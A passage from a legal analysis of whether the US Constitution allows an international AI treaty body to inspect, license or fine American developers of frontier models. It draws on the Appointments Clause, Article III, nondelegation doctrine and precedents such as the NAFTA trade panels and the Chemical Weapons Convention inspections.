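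The worry about rivals also remains, even if the members of a treaty body own no competing business. The Chinese inspector who must approve an American company's training run under the MIRI draft represents a government that wants Chinese companies to catch up. Conflict-of-interest rules could exclude an inspector who held shares in DeepSeek, but not an interest in China's success, because representing China is the inspector's job. The MAGIC consortium would resemble the coal producers even more closely, because it would train frontier models itself and might also set the compute limit that kept American companies from doing so.

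A supporter of the inspection scheme could reply that Congress would impose the ban, and the inspectors would only lift it for runs they approved. Two Supreme Court cases about city ordinances show when that argument works. In 1917 the Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the owners there consented. Chicago could have banned the billboards outright as a nuisance, and the neighbours could only relax the ban. In 1928 the Court struck down a Seattle rule under which a home for the elderly poor needed the consent of two thirds of the nearby owners. It saw no comparable harm in the home, and the neighbours could refuse for selfish reasons or for no reason.

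Training runs could resemble either case. If Congress found that every run above 10^22 FLOP was dangerous unless someone had checked it, the inspectors' consent would be like the Chicago neighbours' consent. But the MIRI draft seems to treat most runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as harmless once checked, since inspectors are expected to approve many of them. It also lets an inspector refuse without giving reasons. That makes the Seattle case the better comparison. The Court objected there that the neighbours owed nobody an official duty, and the objection applies with some force to a foreign official who owes a duty only to Beijing.

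If a court did apply the private rule, the United States could not easily repair the arrangement. When the Fifth Circuit struck down the horseracing law in 2022, Congress fixed the rulemaking provisions with one amendment and did not need the Authority's consent. Congress could not subordinate an international body to the Commerce Department that way, because the other members would have to agree and would probably want the same control for their own ministries. On its own, Congress could change only the domestic effect of the body's decisions, for example by requiring an American agency to approve them before they took effect in the United States.

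## Must officials who regulate Americans be appointed as US officers?

Suppose a foreign inspector refuses an American company permission to train a model. The company could object that Congress gave away too much power. It could also argue that the inspector is applying US law without having been appointed as the Appointments Clause requires. Supporters of the international body would reply that the Clause does not apply because the inspector holds no American office.

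### Who counts as an officer

An officer must hold a continuing position. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), the Supreme Court held that this requirement excluded a surgeon who examined pension applicants when the government called on him and received a fee each time. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), it said the same of a merchant whom a customs official had picked to help revalue one importer's goods. The revaluation bound both the importer and the government, but the merchant served only in that case.

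Some people in temporary jobs are still officers. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court treated an independent counsel as an officer although her job would end when she finished her investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court in 2022 considered how fleeting a temporary post was, whether its duties would pass to a successor, and whether those duties were more than incidental.

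The position must also be established by law, which usually means that a statute sets its duties, pay and method of appointment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Clause applies to people who use an officer's powers without holding such a position. Litigants have raised this question about Elon Musk's work with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit remarked that it would be odd if the Clause did not apply merely because nobody had formally created the post. A judge who agreed would not exempt an AI inspector from the Clause just because a treaty rather than a statute created the job.

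The hardest part of the test is deciding whether the person exercises significant authority under US law. The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen four of its six voting members. The Court accepted that people chosen this way could investigate and gather information, since a congressional committee could do the same. But it held that only officers could make rules, decide which candidates qualified for public money or sue people who broke the law.

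An official can be a US officer without having the power to make final decisions. In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Court held that special trial judges in the Tax Court were officers because they took testimony, ruled on evidence and enforced orders, even in cases that a more senior judge would finally decide. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied the same reasoning to the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges, whom the agency's staff had chosen.

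The method of appointment depends on whether the officer is principal or inferior. Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), inferior officers are those whose work is directed and supervised at some level by officers whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The Court held in that case that the Secretary of Transportation could appoint civilian judges to a military appeals court for the Coast Guard. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could cancel a patent, and no superior in the executive branch could reverse them. The Court held that inferior officers could not have this unreviewable power, and fixed the problem by letting the Senate-confirmed director of the Patent Office review their decisions.

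If the Appointments Clause applied, an inspector who answers to no American would therefore have to be a principal officer, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. An inspector picked by the Chinese government could not meet that requirement.

### Inspecting an American chemical plant

Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* uses the Chemical Weapons Convention to argue against unappointed international inspectors. The convention bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. Such a ban is hard to verify because mustard gas can be made in a vat from two common industrial chemicals, and a laboratory of 1,600 square feet could produce a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year. Inspectors therefore have to visit ordinary industry, and a congressional study estimated that more than 10,000 American sites could be open to inspection.

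The inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that administers the convention. The Secretariat hires them and sends each member country a list of names. A country can reject people on the list before they visit its territory, but it does not choose who is listed.

Inspectors may interview a plant's staff, read its records, take samples and photographs, and bring in testing equipment. How often they visit depends on how dangerous the plant's chemicals are, and they choose some plants at random. Any member country may also demand a "challenge" inspection of any place in another member's territory. The organisation's Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote, and only if the demand is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The MIRI draft would give the United States more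 protection by letting it block a challenge inspection on its own.

When Yoo wrote, Congress had not decided how to put the convention into effect. A House bill would have made it illegal to refuse inspectors entry or impede them, and provided for warrants only in challenge inspections. A bill passed by the Senate also required the government to seek the owner's consent to routine inspections, and to get a warrant if the owner refused.

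The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed later in 1998, gave American officials a larger role in inspections than the House bill did. Besides requiring a warrant when an owner does not consent, the Act has a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent accompany each inspection and lets the President refuse any that could threaten national security. It still penalises people who wilfully obstruct an inspection.

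### Why Yoo thinks the inspectors need an appointment

Yoo reads *Buckley* to mean that the Constitution requires anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law to be appointed as an officer, no matter who pays their salary.

He argues first that the inspectors' authority is federal. A factory owner can normally keep strangers out, and the chemical inspectors can enter an American plant without permission only because Congress has required the owner to admit them. By contrast, an airline that searches a passenger's bag, or a utility that checks its own meter, relies on rights it already has under a contract or the common law.

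He then argues that the authority is significant. The inspectors choose the plant and decide what to examine, and what they find may lead to a criminal prosecution. American police have similar powers, but they usually need a warrant based on probable cause, a court may exclude evidence they obtained unlawfully, and voters can punish the politicians who supervise them. Under the bills that Yoo examined, the only American official who could review the Secretariat's choice of target was the judge who issued a warrant. A company might also have no remedy if an inspector stole its trade secrets, because the convention gives inspectors immunity and the federal law on compensation covers only harm done by federal employees.

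Finally, Yoo argues that the Clause is meant both to keep Congress from choosing executive officials and to stop the government from giving the appointment power away. For the second purpose, he cites *Weiss v. United States* (1994), where Justice David Souter wrote that no branch may abdicate its duties under the Clause, and Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist* No. 77. Hamilton expected the public to blame the President for a bad nomination and both the President and the Senate for a bad appointment. If a foreign inspector abuses an American company, voters can blame neither the President nor the Senate for choosing the inspector.

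Yoo suggested two ways the United States could stay in the convention. Inspectors could enter plants under contracts with the owners. This would work poorly for challenge inspections, where the owner might have something to hide. Alternatively, inspectors could search under federal law if prosecutors could not use what the inspectors found against the owner. Governments could still use the evidence to show that the United States had broken the convention.

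The 1998 Act weakens his argument but does not defeat it. An American judge now authorises entry when an owner objects, and the President can keep inspectors out of a sensitive plant. But the Secretariat still picks most of the sites, and its inspectors carry out the inspections. How much that matters depends on whether the Clause covers people who work for someone other than the United States.

### The reply that inspectors hold no American office

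The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, has answered this question in its opinions. *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996) explains that an officer must be employed by the federal government in a position that carries significant authority, so people outside the government are not officers, however much authority they have. OLC applied this rule to state officials, to private citizens who sue on the government's behalf, and to members of international bodies who were not appointed to represent the United States.

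OLC's main historical example was the Jay Treaty of 1794, which set up commissions to settle a border dispute and old commercial claims between the United States and Britain. For each commission, the President and Senate chose some of the commissioners, the King chose an equal number, and the last one was selected by lot. Opponents said a treaty could not create American offices, let alone allow the King to fill them. Hamilton replied that the commissioners were arbitrators between two countries and not, strictly speaking, officers.

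This history supports a narrower rule than the one OLC drew from it. The commissions were to settle a limited list of disputes and then disband, and OLC itself relied on them for bodies that are "ad hoc or temporary". An AI inspectorate would be permanent. The court decisions OLC cited are also of limited help, because they concerned Americans such as state officials and private plaintiffs, not foreign inspectors.

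Yoo replied to a similar argument that OLC had made to the Senate. If only people already in the government can be officers, he wrote, Congress could have avoided *Buckley* by giving the election commission's powers to Common Cause, a private campaign group, and could let the American Bar Association run courts-martial. He also dismissed *Auffmordt* as a case about someone who merely gave advice or followed instructions, which is hard to accept because the merchant's valuation was final. The case shows that a person can make a binding decision under federal law without being an officer, but it involved only a single valuation of one shipment.

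OLC's better answer to the Common Cause example is that a different rule would prevent the abuse. In its 1996 opinion, OLC acknowledged that giving federal power to outsiders can raise problems under the nondelegation doctrine and the separation of powers. If an inspector is not an officer, the Appointments Clause objection fails, but these other objections could still be raised.

The Office of Legal Counsel later changed its explanation in *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), which rejected the idea that only federal employees can be officers. Congress could not, for example, avoid creating an office by hiring a contractor to run the Justice Department. Under the 2007 test, a continuing position is an office if it carries some of the federal government's sovereign power, such as the power to bind other people for the public's benefit. An inspector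 whose refusal made a training run illegal would seem to have this kind of power, so the 2007 approach is closer to Yoo's.

In January 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) moved back towards its earlier position. Its opinion *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) describes the two older opinions as largely consistent and says the Clause applies only to positions that are part of the federal government. A statutory label does not settle whether a body is part of the government. Amtrak, the passenger railway, counts as part of it even though its statute said it was not a government agency, because Congress created it for public purposes and the government appoints most of its directors. For bodies outside the government, the opinion points to the private nondelegation doctrine instead.

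An international AI body would almost certainly fall outside the government under this test, because the United States would create it jointly with other countries and would not choose most of its leaders. The veto in the MIRI draft would not amount to control. However, the 2025 opinion does not mention international bodies, and it cautions that the test used for Amtrak may not suit every kind of organisation. Courts also do not have to follow OLC opinions.

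### Are countries like American states?

Supporters of an international body can point to a federal appeals court decision about a council of states. Congress had allowed Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington to form a council that planned the region's electricity supply. Its plan constrained the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from federal dams. Home builders objected that the council's members were exercising federal authority without a federal appointment.

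The Ninth Circuit rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the council in *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power and Conservation Planning Council* (1986). The states appointed, paid and directed the council's members. Since the members did not serve under federal law, the court thought it did not matter whether they had significant authority over federal activity. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on this decision in 1996, and a supporter of international control could make the same argument about an inspector whom China appoints, pays and directs.

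Foreign inspectors differ from state officers in where their authority comes from. OLC explained in 2007 that state officers who help enforce federal law usually exercise their own state's power and answer to its voters, but that the analysis would differ if a state officer could act only because federal law authorised it. A Chinese inspector in Texas would be in that position, because China has no authority there for Congress to accept. Texans also cannot vote against the government that sent the inspector.

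The council's main legal power was over a federal agency. The decision would better support an AI body if that body's rulings constrained only the Commerce Department, which then decided what to require of companies.

### How could such an official change Americans' rights?

McGinnis asks how international officials can change Americans' rights at home if they exercise only international authority. In the training case, the inspector's refusal can legally stop the company only if a US statute gives it force, which makes it hard to argue that the inspector is not exercising authority under US law.

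A supporter could answer that Congress made the rule and the inspector's refusal is a fact to which the rule applies, as with the Honduran fishing regulations. But unlike a Honduran official, the inspector would be in Texas specifically to decide whether the American run may proceed.

OLC can concede that the inspector exercises authority under US law and still argue that the Clause does not apply, because the text covers only "Officers of the United States". This reading is reasonable, since the Clause governs how the United States fills its own offices and plainly does not require it to appoint Chinese government officials. But the reading does not show that Congress may give a Chinese official power over an American company, so a court would have to look elsewhere in the Constitution to decide that.

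### Can the President control an inspector he cannot dismiss?

If the Constitution contains such a requirement, it is most likely in Article II, which also requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. The decision mainly protected the states. But the Court also objected that the law handed enforcement to thousands of officials without "meaningful Presidential control", and warned that Congress could weaken the presidency by getting others to execute its laws. The decision did not forbid states to help voluntarily.

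*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned the President's control over officials within the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission needed good cause to dismiss members of a board that regulated auditors, and the Supreme Court assumed that the President needed good cause to dismiss the commissioners. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the President unable to hold the board to account, and it struck down the board members' protection.

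*Trump v. Slaughter* went further by removing a single layer of protection against dismissal. The law allowed the President to dismiss a Federal Trade Commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the administration gave Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter no such reason and told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities. The Court still upheld her dismissal.

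The ruling strengthens an argument that Yoo made when the law was more lenient. *Morrison* had let Congress protect the independent counsel from dismissal without good cause, but Yoo pointed out that the Court stressed the Attorney General's power to dismiss her for good cause. Neither the President nor any other American can dismiss an international inspector for any reason. If protection from dismissal without cause makes a trade commissioner too independent, an inspector's complete protection looks much harder to defend.

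The removal cases do not settle this question, because they concern people who work for the government. Courts have allowed private citizens to sue factories for breaking federal pollution laws, even though the President cannot dismiss those citizens. But a citizen must persuade a judge before the factory has to change anything, while an inspector with the power to refuse a training run could do so without anyone else's agreement.

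A defender might say the President has other kinds of control. Under the 1998 chemical weapons law, he can refuse an inspection on national security grounds. He could expel an AI inspector from the country or tell the Justice Department not to prosecute a company that ignored a refusal.

These powers would help the President less under the MIRI draft. After dismissing Slaughter, he could nominate a replacement who shared his views, but if he expelled a Chinese inspector, China would choose the replacement. Until that person arrived, no run that needed both countries' approval could start. Declining to prosecute would not make an unapproved run lawful, and a later administration might bring charges, so a cautious company would probably still obey a refusal to approve its run.

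Supporters can also cite a separate 1996 opinion, in which OLC concluded that Congress could not stop the President from placing American troops under the operational control of a United Nations commander. They could argue by analogy that a foreign engineer may inspect American computers. But the President commands the armed forces and can take the troops back whenever he chooses. An inspector would direct private citizens, whom the President does not command, and a statute would require them to comply even if he disagreed with the inspector's decision.

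### Applying the test to AI officials

#### An inspector who only reports

The case for requiring an American appointment is weakest for an inspector who counts chips and writes a report, because *Buckley* allowed people who were not officers to investigate and gather information. If the company consents to the visit, Yoo's objection mostly does not apply either, because the inspector does not rely on federal law to enter.

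A visit without consent is harder. Ordinary federal agents can search buildings without being officers because, according to the Office of Legal Counsel, their superiors hold the legal power and limit the agents' discretion. An international inspector has no American superior. Congress could therefore give the power to enter to a US official, who would obtain any warrant and take the inspector along as an expert. The inspector would report to the international body, and American investigators would decide for themselves whether anyone had broken the law.

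The report's consequences also matter. If a US statute automatically enforced the MIRI draft's duty to switch off unverifiable chips, a finding that a site was unverifiable would work as an order to close it, and the official who made the finding would be exercising significant authority.

#### An inspector who can refuse approval

Refusing a company permission to train a model is at least as significant as deciding which candidates may receive campaign money, one of the powers that *Buckley* reserved for officers. Supporters might try to avoid the Clause by sending a different inspector for each run, each hired for one job like the merchant in *Auffmordt*. This might work if applications were rare. But if inspectors reviewed every mid-sized run in Texas, the job would be continuous even if a different person did it each time.

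The Chinese inspector's job would then have most of the features of an American office, but it would belong to another government. The company's Appointments Clause claim would depend on whether the court treated that difference as an exception to the Clause. OLC's opinions and the *Seattle* decision favour the inspector, while Yoo's reading of *Buckley* favours the company. The inspector probably has the better argument under this Clause, because the Supreme Court has never applied it to someone a foreign government appointed and employed. But a ruling for the inspector would leave a foreign official applying federal law without any American supervision, and the Fifth Circuit objected to a lack of supervision in the horseracing case.

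The exception would not cover the American inspector at the same site. The inspector would represent the United States and could also stop the run by withholding approval, so Congress should treat the job as a federal office. The Secretary of Commerce could make the appointment if Congress authorized it and if a Senate-confirmed official could overrule the inspector. Otherwise the President would have to nominate someone for the Senate to confirm.

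#### A Director-General who can change thresholds

A Director-General whose new training threshold immediately bound American companies would be making rules, which is significant authority under *Buckley*. The job would also be continuing, since the same duties would pass to a new holder after each four-year term. No American could overrule an emergency change by setting a different figure. If the Clause applied, the Director-General would therefore be a principal officer.

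The American representative's vote on the Council would not be enough to appoint a candidate as a US officer. The Congressional Research Service notes that others may help find and vet candidates for an office if the official with the appointment power makes the final choice. The President could, in theory, nominate the Council's preferred candidate to an American office and ask the Senate to confirm that person. But after *Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss that officer at will, which China would be unlikely to accept.

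OLC would again answer that the Director-General belongs to an international body and holds no American office. But its 2025 opinion says that an outside body, at least a private one, must work under a federal agency's supervision. If courts apply this requirement to international bodies, a threshold that takes effect before any American agency can review it would be invalid.

The Appointments Clause problem would largely disappear if the new threshold were only a recommendation that the Secretary of Commerce was free to reject. A Senate-confirmed officer would then make the rule, and the Director-General would be an adviser. OLC has long said that the Clause does not cover purely advisory work. But American companies could ignore the new threshold until the Secretary adopted it, even if the Director-General had declared an emergency.

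## Can an international tribunal have the last word on an American company's rights?

A company that thinks a federal agency's decision is unlawful can usually ask a federal court to overturn it. An AI agreement might instead send a developer's appeal to an international tribunal. The United States has accepted something similar for certain import duties since 1989, first under its free trade agreement with Canada, then under NAFTA, and now under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). Panels from two countries can review these duties in place of American courts.

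### How the trade panels work

American producers can ask the government for extra duties on imports that foreign companies sell below fair value (anti-dumping duties) or that foreign governments subsidise (countervailing duties). The Commerce Department decides whether dumping or a subsidy has occurred. The International Trade Commission (ITC) then decides whether the imports injure or threaten to injure an American industry. The losing side can normally challenge the decision in the Court of International Trade, whose judges have life tenure under Article III.

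The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) explains that if the goods come from Canada or Mexico, American courts can no longer review the agencies' decision once either government requests a panel. An American producer that won before the agencies may therefore have to defend that decision before a panel it never agreed to.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Respondents*, filed in a 2006 lawsuit over lumber, describes how the two governments choose a panel. Each government nominates two people from a list of trade experts and may reject up to four of the other's choices. The governments then agree on a fifth member or, if they cannot agree, draw lots to decide which of them chooses. The US Trade Representative picks the American nominees. Panelists may not take instructions from any government, and they are paid only if they sit on a case.

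The panel applies the law of the importing country, including its statutes, regulations and court precedents. A Canadian lawyer may therefore help decide whether the ITC has misread an American statute. The panel can uphold the agency's decision or send it back, but it can't set a duty itself. If it sends the decision back, a US statute requires the agency to "take action not inconsistent with" the ruling.

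A government that objects to a ruling can take it to a committee of three current or former judges, but a private company cannot. The committee may intervene only in cases of serious misconduct or bias, or if the panel gravely breached procedure or plainly exceeded its powers. The fault must also have affected the result and threaten the integrity of the panel system. An ordinary mistake about American law would not be enough.

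The lumber dispute shows how little discretion this can leave the agency. In 2002 the ITC found that Canadian softwood lumber threatened American producers. A panel of three Americans and two Canadians sent the case back several times, and in August 2004 it told the ITC to find that the evidence did not support a threat. The ITC issued that finding within two weeks, so the decision formally came from an American agency although the panel had dictated the result.

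### The 1988 warning and the fallback

Canada insisted on the panels because it did not trust American institutions to be impartial. According to *Constitutionality of Binational Panel Review in Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (Christenson and Gambrel 1989), the Canadians wanted a forum outside the control of American courts and some protection against changes that Congress might make alone. The United States also benefited, because Canadian courts had been unable to review many of Canada's own decisions on duties.

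When Congress considered the agreement in 1988, the Justice Department testified that giving the panels' rulings direct effect would violate the Appointments Clause. Congress gave the rulings direct effect anyway, but it let parties to a panel case challenge the system's constitutionality in the D.C. Circuit, with an appeal to the Supreme Court. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress allowed these challenges because experts disagreed about whether due process permitted it to remove all judicial review.

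Congress also wrote a fallback into the statute. If a court held that a panel could not bind the agencies, the President could accept the panel's decision "as a whole", and the agencies would then have to follow it. The panel would in effect be recommending a decision, and an elected official would be responsible for adopting it. No court could review the President's choice or what the agencies did to carry it out.

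President Reagan promptly issued an order accepting all future panel decisions in advance, in case the fallback ever took effect. President Clinton did the same for NAFTA. These orders would undo much of the fallback's benefit, because no President would have to review a decision before it became binding. Voters could blame the President for the policy of accepting panel decisions, but hardly for any particular decision. The lumber producers later argued that the statute did not allow acceptance in advance. The government replied that nothing in the statute required the President to consider each decision separately.

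The Justice Department changed its position on binding arbitration. William Barr, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), told Congress in 1989 and 1990 that the government could not submit to binding arbitration of any kind unless the arbitrators were appointed as the Appointments Clause requires. OLC dropped that position in 1994. Its *Constitutional Limitations on Federal Government Participation in Binding Arbitration* (1995) explained that an arbitrator hired for one case holds no federal office. By 2006 the Department was defending the trade panels in court.

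### Arbitrators or unappointed judges?

Chen (2012), in *Appointments with disaster*, summarises the case he made against the panels in a 1992 law review article. He argues that the panels violate Article III because they exercise federal judicial power in a way the Constitution does not recognise. He also argues that they violate the Appointments Clause because the method of choosing panelists neither follows the Clause nor fits any exception that lets the government give its authority to people who are not officers.

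Most constitutional scholars who had examined the original proposal disagreed, the Congressional Research Service reports. Some argued that panelists would apply American law only as part of an international agreement, and so would not exercise authority under the laws of the United States. This argument is hard to accept, since the panel applies American statutes and precedents, and the agency obeys because an American statute requires it to.

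Their defenders have a stronger argument, which is that the work is temporary. A trade panelist serves for one case only, like the merchant in *Auffmordt*, whom the Supreme Court did not count as an officer. The U.S. Department of Justice also cited an 1898 opinion in which the Attorney General said that a commissioner who would settle a fixed list of claims over British ships seized in the Bering Sea was not an officer either.

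The government's brief relied most heavily on history. One commission under the Jay Treaty made 565 awards, 553 of them to Americans, and nobody could appeal. Under an 1871 treaty with Britain, an international tribunal reconsidered some ship-seizure cases that the Supreme Court had already decided. The tribunal that the United States and Iran created in 1981 hears Americans' claims against Iran, and neither country's courts can review its decisions.

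The lumber producers replied that none of these agreements had let a partly foreign tribunal decide Americans' rights under American law without their consent. The government said this was wrong and cited a 1935 agreement with Canada about fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged property in the United States. The tribunal under that agreement was to apply American law and practice as well as international law.

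The smelter case rebuts the producers' claim as they worded it, but not their underlying complaint. Like most of the government's other examples, it concerned harm that a foreign government or company had done to Americans. Such claims can damage relations between countries, so the American government has long settled them on its citizens' behalf, sometimes for less than the citizens wanted. A trade panel, by contrast, decides whether an American agency applied American law correctly, and an AI tribunal hearing a developer's appeal would do the same.

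### Four lawsuits without an answer

No court has decided who is right. Opponents who had not taken part in a panel case sued in 1992, and a district court dismissed the suit because only the D.C. Circuit could hear it. The Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, which had lost before a panel, sued in the D.C. Circuit in 1994. It dropped the suit after the United States and Canada opened lumber talks.

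An association of companies and other groups brought the next challenge, *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (1997). Judge Wald held that the association lacked standing and had not met the statute's conditions for suing. The association had complained of jobs lost to NAFTA but had not identified a panel case that harmed any of its members. The court upheld the requirement to go through a panel first, but said that cutting off all review of constitutional claims would raise serious due process concerns.

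The Coalition sued again in 2005, after the ITC reversed its finding on Canadian lumber. It also complained that an American panelist had a conflict of interest because he was representing a client before the ITC in another case. Canada joined the suit to defend the panels. Judges Randolph and Edwards, who had written separately about delegation in the methyl bromide case, were both hearing the case, so the Coalition seemed likely to get an answer.

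After the oral argument, the two governments settled the lumber dispute and the United States permanently revoked the duties. The statute allows a challenge only "regarding a determination" by an agency, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, Executive Committee v. United States* (2006) that the settlement left no determination to challenge. The Coalition warned that it would probably face another panel once the settlement expired, but the court dismissed the case.

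Company groups with real losses have gone to court twice, and both times a deal between governments ended the dispute before a ruling. The panels' survival is therefore weak evidence that they are constitutional. American lumber producers still say the panels are unconstitutional, and the U.S. Lumber Coalition's *USMCA Chapter 10 Binational Panel Review Should Be Eliminated* repeats the Appointments Clause objection against the current version of the panels.

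### When may Congress keep a dispute from judges?

The Article III objection depends on what kind of dispute the tribunal hears. Congress lets officials without life tenure decide millions of cases, from pensions to patents. The Supreme Court has allowed this mainly for what it calls public rights, a category it introduced in *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856). In that case, the Treasury had seized a customs collector's land without first going to court, because he owed it money. The Court said that Congress could choose whether to send some matters involving public rights to judges, but it could not take away from the courts any matter that was by its nature a traditional lawsuit.

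Import duties are among the oldest public rights. For much of American history, the President changed them without a judge reviewing the figures, and in 1933 the Court said that nobody has a legal right to keep an existing duty. The Justice Department argued that if Congress could give these decisions to the executive alone, it could also give them to a panel.

In the 1980s the Court became more flexible about other disputes. In *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), it upheld a law that made pesticide companies arbitrate how much they owed for using one another's safety data. Courts could overturn an award only for fraud, misconduct or misrepresentation. The next year, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Schor*, the Court weighed how much power the courts kept, how important the right was and why Congress had bypassed the courts. OLC's 1995 opinion and the government's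 2006 brief both relied on this balancing.

The Court has since become stricter. In *Stern v. Marshall* (2011), a bankruptcy judge had awarded the model Anna Nicole Smith more than $400 million because her stepson had interfered with a gift she expected from her husband. The Court held that the judge, who did not have life tenure, could not enter a final judgment on this claim because it was an ordinary state-law dispute between two people and did not come from a federal regulatory scheme.

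In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court required a court to hear the claim even though the government was a party and the claim came from a federal statute. After a proceeding before its own judge, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge-fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that they were entitled to a jury because the fine was meant to punish, which is traditionally a job for courts, and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud. He treated public rights as an exception that courts should apply with care, and explained it largely by history, with examples that included customs duties, immigration, public lands and public benefits.

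*Jarkesy* does not undermine the trade panels' best Article III argument, because import duties are on the Court's list of matters that the executive has historically been allowed to decide without the courts. The decision weakens the case for a new tribunal in a field where the executive has no such history.

### The courts that judged slave ships

Americans argued about international judges long before there were trade panels. To suppress the slave trade, Britain made treaties with several countries from 1817 that set up courts with judges from both sides. If a navy captured a suspected slave ship, one of these courts could condemn it and free the people on board. Britain invited the United States to join.

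The law professor Eugene Kontorovich, who recovered this history in a 2009 article, shows that the Monroe administration refused partly on constitutional grounds. John Quincy Adams, then Secretary of State, doubted that the government could put Americans before a court with foreign judges. Congress could not impeach those judges for corruption, and their rulings on American statutes could not be appealed to the Supreme Court. Kontorovich takes this as evidence that people close to the founding thought the Constitution limited the power a treaty could give an international court, and he uses it to argue against American membership of the International Criminal Court.

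The United States eventually joined in 1862, when President Lincoln's administration signed a treaty with Britain to create mixed courts in New York, Sierra Leone and the Cape of Good Hope. The Senate approved the treaty, but the courts never heard a case, so nobody tested them.

Both sides can use this episode. Adams's objections apply closely to an AI tribunal, but he also had non-constitutional reasons, including a strong dislike of British officers searching American ships. The 1862 treaty shows that a later President and Senate thought the objections could be overcome. But the treaty is a poor precedent for letting an international court punish an American company for what it did in Texas, because the treaty's courts were to decide what happened to captured ships, while crew members would face criminal charges in their own countries.

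### A developer's appeal

Suppose the Commerce Department refuses a company's application for a training run, and Congress has made a tribunal in The Hague the only place to appeal. The tribunal's judges come from the United States, China and other countries, and they apply the American licensing statute.

The government would argue that permission to train is a public right, since Congress created the licence and could have banned the runs. It could cite *Oil States Energy Services v. Greene's Energy Group* (2018), which let an agency cancel patents because a patent is a privilege that the government grants. The company would answer that it needed no permission to run its own computers until Congress required a licence. The lumber case is different because the producers there wanted a tax on their competitors' goods, which nobody is entitled to.

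A court might well let an agency make the first decision, as agencies do for many kinds of licence. Giving the tribunal the last word is harder to defend. In *Oil States*, a patent owner could still appeal to a federal court, and the justices said they were not deciding whether the system would be valid if no court ever took part. The Court has allowed decisions in some benefit programmes to be final without a judge's review, such as rulings on certain Medicare claims by officers hired by private insurers. But stopping a company from using property it already owns is much more serious than refusing to reimburse a medical bill.

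A fine would be even harder to defend. Suppose the tribunal could order a company to pay $50 million for exceeding the training-compute threshold. The government would point out that *Jarkesy* did not overrule *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury. A limit on FLOP looks more like a technical safety rule than like a ban on fraud. But employers could challenge those workplace fines in a federal appeals court. A fine that no American court could review would go beyond what the Court allowed in *Atlas Roofing*, and the majority that decided *Jarkesy* would be unlikely to extend *Atlas Roofing* that far. The tribunal could not impose prison sentences, because only a court can convict someone of a federal crime.

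Copying the NAFTA fallback, by requiring the President to accept each ruling before it took effect, would largely answer the Appointments Clause objection. It would not solve this problem, because the President is not a judge either. The fallback works for duties because Congress may let the President set them without a court. If a fine requires a court, the President's acceptance would not be enough.

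Consent is a stronger argument for the tribunal. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that a litigant can give up its own right to an Article III judge, although the courts must still ask whether an arrangement weakens the judiciary as an institution. If a developer could choose between a federal court and the tribunal, few judges would object if it chose the tribunal. Under the trade panel system, however, one side can force the other out of court. An AI statute might instead require every licence applicant to agree to the tribunal in advance, but a company that could not lawfully train a model without signing would have a good argument that it had not really consented.

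How the tribunal is staffed also matters. Supporters of a permanent court with salaried judges could not argue, as defenders of the trade panels can, that its members serve for only one case. They would have to rely on the argument that the judges hold no American office. Separate panels for each appeal would look more like arbitration, but a NAFTA panel has 315 days to reach a final decision, and a developer might not want to wait that long to use its chips.

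Most of these difficulties disappear if only governments can appear before the tribunal. Suppose China complains that the Commerce Department has been approving training runs that the agreement forbids, and the tribunal agrees. The United States would have an obligation to China to comply, as it had to Mexico after the consular-access ruling at issue in *Medellín*, but the companies' licences would remain valid under American law. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether it had authority to revoke them, and a company that lost its licence could sue in federal court. The MIRI draft's complaint procedure works this way. Even if its Council demanded that the United States give up hardware, no one could take chips from a private owner without an American law authorising it.

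## Does it matter whether the power is given by treaty or by ordinary statute?

Congress approved NAFTA, including its trade panels, by ordinary majorities in both houses. McGinnis doubts that this was enough. He thinks two thirds of the Senate could have authorised such panels in a treaty, even though Congress could not create them by statute. If he is right, supporters of an AI agreement would need up to 67 votes in the Senate, but a treaty would avoid most objections based on appointments and judicial power.

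### Four rules a court could adopt

McGinnis compares four rules for cases in which an international body's decisions bind Americans directly.

He sees a clear-statement rule in *Medellín*, which he calls the administrative law model. The rule would permit a delegation by either statute or treaty. Judges could also use it to limit how much power the body receives. If an AI statute let a body limit "training" without mentioning further training of existing models, a court could read the statute narrowly to exclude it.

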